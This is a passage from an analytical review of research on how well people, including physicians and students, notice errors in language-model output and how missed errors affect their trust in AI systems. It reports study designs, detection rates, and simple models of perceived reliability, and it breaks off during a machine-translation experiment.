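The d′ values are calculated from the pooled percentages, with "unsure" responses counted as not flagged. Without a warning, participants accepted half of the minor hallucinations as accurate and were unsure about another quarter. They accepted 27% of the major ones.

Without the warning, participants missed most minor hallucinations, but they flagged them almost three times as often as correct answers, so they had some ability to recognise them. Nahar and colleagues describe detection without the warning as at or below chance, apparently taking chance to be 50%, but someone who guessed would have flagged correct and incorrect answers equally often.

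The warning helped participants catch more errors without making them reject more correct answers, but it had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared the answers. In the Moses experiments, attempts to make people more careful usually led them to catch more errors but also to reject more correct answers.

These percentages may not apply to current chatbots, because the answers came from GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model, which was prompted to write believable errors. Some of the major hallucinations are closer to visible failures than to fluent errors. Accuracy ratings also measure detection imperfectly. One minor hallucination gave Napoleon's height as 5 feet 4 inches instead of 5 feet 6.5 inches. A participant who noticed this error might still reasonably have rated the answer as fairly accurate, and the study would have counted the error as missed.

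### Feedback that is often or always wrong

Wrong feedback did less damage in a 2025 trial of mathematics teaching. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who all worked on twelve problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model, which contained errors in none, half or all cases, depending on the group. The fourth received no feedback.

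Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more often it was wrong, so they must have noticed at least some of the errors. Those who had done better on a preliminary test were better at recognising the faulty feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong took longer and were more confused than those who had none, but they also learned more. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that noticing the mistakes made these learners think harder about the problems.

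That explanation is plausible, but overall accuracy ratings do not show which errors a learner caught. Wrong feedback on every problem also gives a learner many chances to become suspicious. In the trial, learners made significant gains when feedback was always right or always wrong, but not when it was wrong half the time. If that pattern is real, occasional errors, which are the kind chatbot users usually meet, may do more harm than constant ones. Each group had only about 60 people, though, so the difference could be due to chance.

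The type of error may also explain why the math learners did better than the statistics learners. *Math Education with Large Language Models*, by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, found that people learned more from incorrect explanations than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations. The incorrect explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers, but a learner could still pick up the right method from them. In the statistics study, the chatbot was wrong about the material people were trying to learn.

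### Which errors stand out

These studies used different readers and tasks, so their detection rates cannot be combined to rank error types. They do suggest what makes an error noticeable. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, larger distortions were much easier to notice, as the theory of partial matching would predict. For example, neon green is further than pale violet from any color people associate with the sun.

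*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 real conversations and found 12 responses that contained factual claims. Nine of those responses had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as numbers that were slightly off or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Users did not always notice, and in two cases they chose the response with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to give a detection rate, and users may have chosen those two responses for other reasons.

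A wrong number is easier to notice if it is absurdly large or contradicts another number on the page. Even then, readers may overlook it, as many probably did when Theta's own population figures contradicted its claim about Brazil. An invented book title usually offers no such clue, because real books have all sorts of titles. But a reader who thinks to look it up in a library catalogue can find out in a minute whether the book exists.

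Faulty reasoning often takes more work to check because the reader has to follow each step. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students' accounts suggest that they spot obvious errors in familiar material but miss flawed reasoning where they lack subject knowledge. These accounts are limited evidence, because students cannot describe errors they never noticed. The engineering students caught most of the faulty physics solutions, probably because they could compare each final answer with their own. Readers can't make that comparison when the mistake is in the middle of an essay or a long explanation. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), a follow-up to the statistics study, Li, Song and colleagues found that learners were better at detecting errors with logical fallacies when the chatbot gave shorter answers.

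Omissions may be the hardest flaws to notice because they leave no wrong words on the page. However, in a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors in AI-drafted messages to patients.

### Why detection rates differ

Detection rates in these studies range from 15% to 92%, partly because the tasks differed. Deutsch and Oca asked students whether each solution was correct, and Nahar and colleagues asked for an accuracy rating after each answer. The statistics learners could report errors, but they were also trying to solve problems and learn the subject. People in the Moses experiments likewise caught fewer errors when they had to answer the questions as well as look for distortions.

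Detection also depends on how common errors are. Half of the physics solutions were wrong, as were two-thirds of the answers in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. Errors are much rarer in everyday use. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the "prevalence effect", documented in visual search, in which people answer "no" more often when targets are rare and miss a larger share of them.

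If the same happens with chatbots, users will miss more errors as the systems improve. Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong and a reader judges answers as the engineering students did. Out of 1,000 answers, she catches 46 of the 50 wrong ones but also flags 200 of the 950 correct ones. Fewer than one in five of the answers she flags are wrong, so she has good reason to become less suspicious. If she reduced her false-alarm rate to 2% while her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) stayed at 2.2, she would catch only about 56% of the errors instead of 92%.

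The third difference is whether readers have correct information available. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 560 people, using answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw Google's top three results, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results. The search results included a correct answer in about nine cases out of ten.

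| Kind of answer | Average accuracy rating (1–5), no search results | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap between the ratings of correct answers and minor hallucinations, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when participants were shown the results and 0.74 when they searched themselves. Minor hallucinations still scored above the middle of the scale. Participants who enjoy analytical thinking gave lower ratings to major hallucinations but not to minor ones.

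Participants with search results also rated the language model slightly lower, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 without them. Nahar and colleagues attribute this partly to participants learning that its answers were wrong and partly to the extra reading. Their third group had to search for every question. The statistics learners could have searched just as easily but were not required to.

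## How much subject knowledge helps

People who know a subject should catch more errors than people who don't. The statistics learners who reported so few of their chatbot's mistakes were using it because they did not yet know statistics. But an expert may know the relevant fact, recognize that a claim is implausible, or be in the habit of checking, and each of these protects against different errors.

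Suppose a chatbot states that a healthy adult may take up to 10 grams of paracetamol a day. A pharmacist knows the limit is 4 grams. A nurse who has forgotten the limit may still sense that 10 grams, or twenty ordinary tablets, is far too much. A medical editor may know neither the limit nor a normal dose, but she routinely looks up every dose. If the chatbot had said 5 grams, the pharmacist and the editor would still have caught the error, but the nurse might well have missed it.

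In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had noticed hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by poor content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. Only 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. But a user usually has to know something about the subject to see that an answer is plainly wrong.

### Experts and semantic illusions

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether people still overlook a wrong word when it contradicts something they know very well. Graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. One question was about the US state where the forty-niners were searching for oil, although they were searching for gold. Because each group was expert in only one field, the researchers could separate the effect of subject knowledge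 from that of being a generally careful reader.

The students fell for the illusion less often in their own field and were less likely to repeat the wrong detail later. But they still missed some errors there, even when the wrong words were bolded and underlined. Cantor and Marsh conclude that experts, like other people, sometimes use a shortcut to judge a statement instead of recalling the fact. Expertise therefore reduces knowledge neglect but does not eliminate it, at least among people told to look for errors.

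### Novices and flawed charts

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people lack the knowledge to judge an output. Their 20 participants had no training or professional experience in data analysis or design. Each received data about films or cars and used ChatGPT for three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform best. Three researchers with experience in chart design examined the 178 resulting charts. They judged 22 unusable and another 20 barely usable, and found an average of 1.89 design flaws per chart. Truncated axes, which can make small differences look large, occurred 50 times.

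Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in the outputs at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. One described a chart as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although the charts in that participant's sessions averaged 2.4 flaws. Participants also wrote down 11 false conclusions about the data. Ten came from cluttered or badly designed charts, and participants had copied none of the 11 from ChatGPT.

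Some of the problems could not be seen in the charts. Two participants asked about trends in film budgets and takings, and received almost identical-looking line charts that showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other. A trained analyst would probably ask which it was, because she knows that the choice can reverse a trend. In 60 sessions, participants tried to verify data or calculations only three times, but tried to remove visual clutter 16 times. Although they could see the clutter, 11 of those 16 attempts to remove it failed.

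The study by Lee and colleagues had no expert group, so it cannot show how many of the flaws an experienced analyst would have caught while doing the same tasks.

### Junior and senior doctors with the same wrong advice

A direct comparison requires giving novices and experts the same wrong output. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* with 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

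The residents read 15 written reports of fictitious breast scans, which ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a statement interpreting it. For every case, some residents saw an estimate that matched the radiologists' opinion, while others saw a wrong one, off by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then decided how to manage the patient, for example with a biopsy or routine screening.

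In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with advice from a simulated AI system rather than a language model. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the system's suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

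| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 points |
| Residents, years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 points |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

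The more experienced readers did better with wrong advice in both studies. For the advanced residents, the difference was one decision in 75. For the junior residents, wrong estimates made the biggest difference in the cancer cases. When the estimate made a cancer look less dangerous, they chose the right management 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

Yet very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions so often that they misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with them. The advanced residents may have been much harder to mislead because their reports already put the findings into words, so they did not have to interpret an image. The radiologists had also just seen the system get ten cases right in a row, which could explain the difference too. So could chance, since each group of residents had only ten people.

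Everyone in the residents' study worked with an estimate, so the 32-point difference for junior residents combines the harm from wrong estimates with any help from right ones. That help may be considerable, since accepting most advice increases a novice's benefit when it is right as well as the harm when it is wrong. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, support from a language model raised correct decisions among non-specialists from 60.0% to 84.6%, while the gain among expert specialists was too small to be statistically reliable.

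The advanced residents were better than the junior residents at telling right estimates from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 5 in the right estimates and 1 in the wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the junior residents. Experts could also resist wrong advice by accepting less advice of any kind, but that would not explain the advanced residents' higher confidence in the right estimates.

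### Trials of physicians

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult answers from GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the GPT-4o answers for one group, while the other group's answers had no such errors.

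In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians offered flawed ChatGPT answers scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered error-free answers scored 84.9%. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the answers affected only those who consulted it, the gap among them was about 17 points, not 12. Part of that gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. The trial shows that physicians are vulnerable despite their medical training, but it included no novices, so it doesn't show how much more vulnerable they would be without that training.

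*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues with a similar result. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

Physicians may also have knowledge that they fail to use. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's answers to six cases. Three of the answers contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light that rated each answer, and this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. A red light marks an answer as suspect but doesn't give the right diagnosis, so some of the improvement probably came from medical knowledge that the other physicians also had.

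### Noticing an error and acting on it

The junior residents were less confident in the wrong estimates than in the right ones, so they seem to have had some doubts, but their decisions still got much worse. To act on a doubt, a reader needs an alternative and enough confidence to prefer it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the choice of an AI system called CORA, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's choice, then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

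In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did. These physicians knew the right answer and had read the sources, but a passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without establishing the answer.

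These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the passages experimentally. The physicians rated each passage after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them.

Physicians also had some reason to defer to CORA. In another 171 cases, the physician started with the wrong answer and CORA was right. So when exactly one of them was right, it was CORA 78% of the time. A physician who knew this would have had good reason to doubt herself whenever they disagreed. The more accurate a system is, the more confident an expert needs to be to overrule it, even when she is right.

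The raters in *EduPanel* showed a different pattern. All 12 had a degree and teaching experience. They first scored 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw a language model's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each, and could revise their own scores. Their agreement averaged 2.73 out of 5 for the model's planted errors and 3.85 for its correct scores. A randomly chosen planted error received lower agreement than a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance). The raters caught 29% of the errors that were two points off on the five-point scale and 55% of those four points off.

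But the experts revised their own scores in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the model was right. *EduPanel* concludes that experts often recognise a problematic output without necessarily changing their ratings. However, a rater who spots a wrong score has no reason to change her own, so the low revision rate does not show that experts failed to act on the errors they noticed. The errors they missed also did little damage, because they usually kept their first scores, and only 17% of the revisions after a planted error moved towards the wrong score.

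Like the *EduPanel* raters, the dermatology physicians answered before they saw any advice, but they gave up right answers more readily. Their questions had a single correct answer and CORA showed them apparent evidence for its choice, whereas the raters were scoring teaching videos, which is partly a matter of taste. The researchers had also told the raters to verify the model's scores and not copy them.

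### Experts outside their specialty

One of the teaching videos placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Replication happens before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented on lacking the knowledge to judge it. Their knowledge of teaching did not help them catch the mistake, which the language model flagged.

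*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gives an example from engineering. A model wrote that a microphone array had been tested at a certain place and time before it was deployed. A scientist in the field recognised that the order of events was wrong, but a developer of the system, who knew more about language models, missed the error. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the cases of Rosenbaum and Edwards, who failed to recognise an invented quotation despite their knowledge of AI.

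Outside her specialty, an expert lacks the facts and has little sense of what is normal. She can still apply her habit of checking, but she may not know which claims to check or where to look. Someone reading a translation without knowing the original language is in much the same position. Even the junior residents were experts by most standards, since they had finished medical school, but they lacked experience in breast imaging.

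In some subjects, a habit of checking matters more than memory. No lawyer knows every case, so an invented one may not contradict anything she remembers, but she can look it up in a legal database. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that hallucinations appeared in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. These lawyers had the training and the means to check, but presumably did not do so. The paper argues that people without lawyers will probably fare worse, because they may start from a mistaken idea of the law and the model's answers then build on it. Court filings cannot settle whether this is true, because they do not show how many errors lawyers caught or how many a layperson would have missed in the same text.

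In programming, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) cites research in which novices struggled to verify language models' output and came to rely on it too much. Kabir and colleagues' finding that familiarity with a topic made no significant difference is weak evidence against an expert advantage. Their study had 12 participants, and in a sample that small a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their participants could also run the code, and even a beginner can see that something is wrong when a program crashes.

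Experts and others may also judge text differently because of how carefully they read rather than how much they know. This was probably the case in Wu and Aji's study, where many of the errors were obvious.

### How large the advantage is

The two breast-imaging studies give the clearest estimates. Wrong advice reduced accuracy by 31 percentage points more among the least experienced readers than among the most experienced in the residents' study, and by 23 points more in the radiologists' study. Both differences are large, and general skill can't explain the second, because all three groups of radiologists did about equally well with correct advice.

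But the estimates come from 47 readers in one branch of medicine. Each piece of advice was a single number or category, sometimes with a short interpretation, and it fell within the field the experienced readers had trained in. Generated text often contains dozens of claims from several fields. A cardiologist who reads a summary about a patient with heart and kidney disease may notice a wrong heart drug but miss a dose that is wrong for the patient's kidneys.

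## What happens to trust when an error goes unnoticed

If the cardiologist doesn't notice that the kidney dose is wrong, the summary gives her no reason to trust the system less. Her trust would probably stay the same, but testing this requires measuring both error detection and trust in the same people.

### Planted errors in AI explanations

For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a step-by-step explanation. Half of the verdicts matched the consensus of people who had labelled the situations for an earlier dataset, and half contradicted it.

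GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the explanations, and the researchers checked that they were sound. They left some unchanged and put one error in each of the others. For an omission, they removed a step the verdict depended on. For a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with the rest. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail found in neither the picture nor the description.

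Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
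| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants missed about 60% of the omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the clean explanations, so some of the omissions they caught were probably lucky guesses. Omissions lowered trust by 0.37 points, a statistically reliable drop in Park and colleagues' own analysis, although they write that omissions left trust largely unchanged.

Some of the missed omissions may not count as errors. For example, an explanation might go from "a man is taking a stranger's wallet" to "he is acting wrongly" with no mention that theft is wrong. Most readers would fill in that step themselves.

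Six AI models given the same question as the participants also missed omissions more often than contradictions, detecting 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a separate test, telling a model to look for a missing premise raised its detection of omissions from 31% to 90%, but also raised its false alarms on clean explanations from 20% to 50%.

Park and colleagues also report that omissions are the most common error in explanations written by current models. This finding is less certain because they used GPT-5.2 to classify the errors. In one check, GPT-5.2 flagged errors in 23% of its own explanations, but with the same instructions it also wrongly flagged 20% of error-free ones. Many of the omissions it counted may not be real.

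### Trust after noticed and missed errors

The researchers then divided the participants who had seen a flawed explanation into those who reported an error and those who did not.

| Participants | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a flawed explanation and reported an error | 3.30 | 1.99 |
| Saw a flawed explanation and reported none | 4.08 | 3.12 |
| Saw a clean explanation | 4.21 | 3.23 |

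Participants who missed the error trusted the system about as much as those who were shown no error, and the 0.11-point difference could be due to chance. Trust was more than a point lower among those who reported an error.

In 27.5% of the omission cases, a participant missed the error and also rated agreement or trust at 5 or higher. The figures for contradictions and hallucinations were 14.5% and 13.0%. (An appendix gives 42% and 35% for omissions, depending on the verdict, which is hard to reconcile with 27.5%, so the exact figure is doubtful.)

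The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations at random by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

| Tone | Reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

Participants reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, but they didn't trust the system more. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny. However, the percentages in this table appear to include error-free explanations, because participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones on average, well above all three figures. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not the errors existed, without making them worse at telling flawed explanations from error-free ones.

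### Do trusting people look less closely?

The researchers decided who saw a flawed explanation but not who noticed the flaw, so the gap may partly reflect how much people trusted AI beforehand. In the statistics study, learners who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors.

Participants' opinion of the verdict could also affect their error reports and trust ratings. With an error-free explanation, 4% reported an error and average trust was 4.45 when the verdict matched the consensus, compared with 27% and 1.97 when it went against the consensus. Some people apparently called the reasoning faulty because they disliked its conclusion.

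Participants who reported errors had more often seen unpopular verdicts and conspicuous errors, both of which went with low trust. If trust depended only on the verdict and the type of error, this difference would produce a gap of roughly 0.5 points between the two groups, based on the published averages. The actual gap was 1.13 points, which leaves about half to be explained by noticing the error or by differences between the participants.

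Comparing the types of explanation avoids part of the problem, because participants did not choose which type they saw. Contradictions raised the share of participants who reported an error by 53.5 percentage points and lowered average trust by 0.90 points. If a contradiction lowers trust only among people who notice it, those people must have lowered their ratings by about 1.7 points on average (0.90 ÷ 0.535). The same calculation gives 1.5 points for omissions and 2.0 for hallucinations. These estimates are fairly close, as they should be if noticing an error is what lowers trust. But a contradiction could also leave readers vaguely dissatisfied even when they can't say that anything is wrong, and then the estimates would be too high.

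The study's design also limits what it can show about ordinary use. Readers can't look up the right answer to a moral question, and participants had to say whether there was an error before rating their trust, so those who answered "yes" may have felt obliged to give a low rating.

### Telling people the right answer

A stronger test would randomly assign who learns that the system was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran such an experiment with 420 psychology students. The students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. About half then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. A random half of the students learned the right answer after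 each conversation.

In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against a correct answer in which students had 95% confidence on average. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers relied far less on the chatbot that had misled them. Among students who didn't learn them, a chatbot's record made no reliable difference, and the ten-point gap in favour of the worse chatbot could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the feedback at random, so the students' earlier trust in AI cannot explain the result. Students who received feedback were also more willing to follow the chatbot that had been right, so the feedback cannot simply have made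 them suspicious of everything.

An earlier experiment in the same paper ended with a question that students were unsure about, and they received no feedback. They adopted the chatbot's answer 90% of the time if it had been right before and 89% of the time if it had been wrong. Yet they rated the always-wrong chatbot as incorrect more often than the always-right one, 4.0 against 3.0 out of 7. Some apparently suspected a problem but did not act on the suspicion.

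When the chatbot disagreed with a student in the main experiment and gave no feedback, it persuaded the student 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Students therefore rejected about half of these false answers in the earlier conversations, but this did not make them more cautious in the final one. They may have needed confirmation that the chatbot was wrong before they would trust it less.

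The experiment differs from everyday use in three important ways. The researchers instructed the model to argue as persuasively as possible, even for false answers, and a real chatbot would seldom be wrong four times in a row. They also removed a clue people normally use to judge an adviser, namely how often it agrees with them.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied how a model's agreement with people's own judgments affects their reliance on it. People predicted whether participants in a speed-dating event would want to meet again, and saw a computer model's prediction for each pair. In the first 20 cases, which most people felt sure about, the model matched the majority's prediction 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. Nobody learned whether the predictions were correct. In the next ten cases, people relied more on the model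 if it had agreed with them more often. In a second experiment, people learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases, and from then on their reliance depended mostly on that figure rather than on agreement.

Agreement can be a useful clue for someone who knows the subject. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, a 2018 paper on advice-taking, points out that agreement rises in step with an adviser's accuracy if the two people judge independently and both do better than chance. For questions with two possible answers, a user who is right with probability p agrees with an adviser who is right with probability q this often:

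agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A user who is right 80% of the time agrees with a 90% accurate adviser in 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 56%, so she has some chance of telling them apart by how often she agrees with them. A user who is only guessing agrees with both half the time. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the students got half of the first four questions wrong and the chatbot agreed with them on half, so they could not judge its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. People who know more about the subject could do better than these students, even without feedback.

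### How missed errors raise perceived reliability

Users who receive no feedback may simply assume that an answer is right unless they notice a problem. A simple model illustrates what follows from this assumption. Let a be the system's accuracy, d the user's detection rate and f her false-alarm rate. She flags a share (1 − a)d of all answers because they are wrong and she notices, and a share af although they are right. If she counts all the others as right, then

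perceived reliability = 1 − [(1 − a)d + af]

Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and the user never mistakes a correct answer for an error. If she catches 15% of its errors, about the rate at which the statistics learners reported them, she will think it is right 97% of the time. If she catches 60%, she will still think it is right 88% of the time.

| Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Perceived reliability | Perceived minus actual | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 |
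|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 170 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 80 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 90 |
| 0.80 | 0.394 | 0.155 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 121 |

Between the second and third rows, the system's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the user's detection rate falls from 60% to 10%. The system makes half as many errors, but she accepts more of them, 90 per 1,000 answers instead of 80. The gap between perceived and actual reliability widens slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. Such a large fall in detection is only an assumption, and at 90% accuracy the gap exceeds 0.08 only if she catches fewer than one error in five. But detection could well fall as a system improves, because errors become rarer and the easiest ones to spot may disappear first.

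The last row uses the detection rate for omissions and the false-alarm rate from the experiment by Park and colleagues. Out of 1,000 answers, the user flags 79 of the 200 wrong ones and 124 of the 800 right ones. She estimates the system's reliability at 79.7%, close to the true 80%, because she happens to reject about as many right answers (124) as she accepts wrong ones (121). About three out of five of the answers she flags are right. She would appear well calibrated in a survey that compared her estimate with the true accuracy, although she often cannot tell which answers to trust.

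Unlike the model, real users start with expectations about the system, forget some of its answers and take some errors more seriously than others. The model also gives every answer equal weight, whereas an error seems to lower people's trust more than a correct answer raises it.

### Errors discovered later

Much of the evidence on how discovered errors affect trust comes from simpler systems than chatbots. *How users adjust trust in automation* (Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto, 2016) found that a wrong recommendation from an automated aid lowered users' trust by more than a right one raised it. Trust fell less if the task turned out well despite the wrong recommendation.

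*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how people's trust in an image-recognition program changed after each recommendation it made. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then had to say, in 40 trials, which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw the program's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the program from 0 to 100.

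| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Participants lost the most trust when the program's bad advice led them to abandon a right answer. They lost less when they ignored the bad advice and answered correctly, although the program had made the same mistake. At these rates, about three or four good recommendations make up for one that misleads someone.

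These participants got feedback on every trial, so they found out about every error. Their trust ended up reflecting how good the program was, averaging 56.6 among those whose program was right 70% of the time, 73.8 at 80% and 81.6 at 90%. Someone who mistakes a wrong recommendation for a right one would presumably raise her trust by a point or two instead of lowering it by about four or five.

Discovering an error can also make people trust a system too little. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, a 2021 study of people making predictions with AI, found that trust generally grew as users saw accurate results. But after following the AI had hurt them, they trusted it less on the next task and made larger errors. The AI was better than they were on average, so they lost some of the benefit of its advice.

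Chatbot users describe more varied reactions. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants said their experiences with hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Participants may misremember how much they trusted a chatbot before, and the survey did not control how serious the errors were. But the result suggests that noticing an error often does not lower people's trust, at least by their own account.

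Some participants who lost trust had not known about hallucinations and seem to have lost that trust during the survey, when they saw an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." This person had learned of only one error, in someone else's answer, but began to doubt every answer they had received before. The model of perceived reliability does not account for this reaction, because in that model an answer once accepted stays accepted.

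Some users keep their trust even after an error they could easily discover. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes a participant who went on trusting ChatGPT after it told them to use a "Zigzag" menu option that did not exist in the software. One person's reaction proves little, but a user who can't find a menu option may think they are looking in the wrong place.

The delay before an error is discovered may also matter. In the experiments with feedback, people learned the right answer almost immediately and could easily connect it with the advice. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in everyday life often comes late, and that an outcome such as that of a job application depends on many things besides the advice. An applicant whose letter repeats a chatbot's mistake about the employer may receive only a standard rejection and have no way of knowing whether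 the mistake contributed to it.

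## Machine translation as a test of fluency against accuracy

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning", which Facebook automatically translated as "attack them". Martindale and Carpuat cite the case in *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) as an example of what can happen when people trust a wrong translation. A reader who doesn't know the original language can't tell from such a translation that it is wrong.

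Translation is a good subject for experiments on fluent errors because researchers can check the output against the original text and can vary fluency and accuracy separately. For example, a German sign might say that a museum is closed on Mondays. "The museum has Mondays closed" is clumsy but accurate, while "The museum is closed on Sundays" is fluent but wrong. A tourist who knows no German will notice only the clumsy wording, although only the wrong day could lead her to arrive when the museum is closed. Researchers can show each kind of translation to different people and compare how their trust changes.

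### Clumsy and misleading translations

Martindale and Carpuat showed 89 people in the United States five machine-translated news passages, presented as the work of a single system. The first three passages and the fifth were good translations. For the fourth, 29 people saw a good translation, 32 a clumsy one and 28 a fluent one with the wrong meaning, all of the same original passage. After each translation, participants rated their trust in it and in the system, then read a human translation and reported whether their trust had changed.

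Martindale and Carpuat expected the misleading translation to reduce trust more than the clumsy one, because people lose a lot of trust in automated aids after following their bad advice. To make sure the misleading translation had misled people, they asked participants to choose between two summaries with opposite meanings. From the misleading group, they kept only those who chose the wrong summary, which matched the translation.

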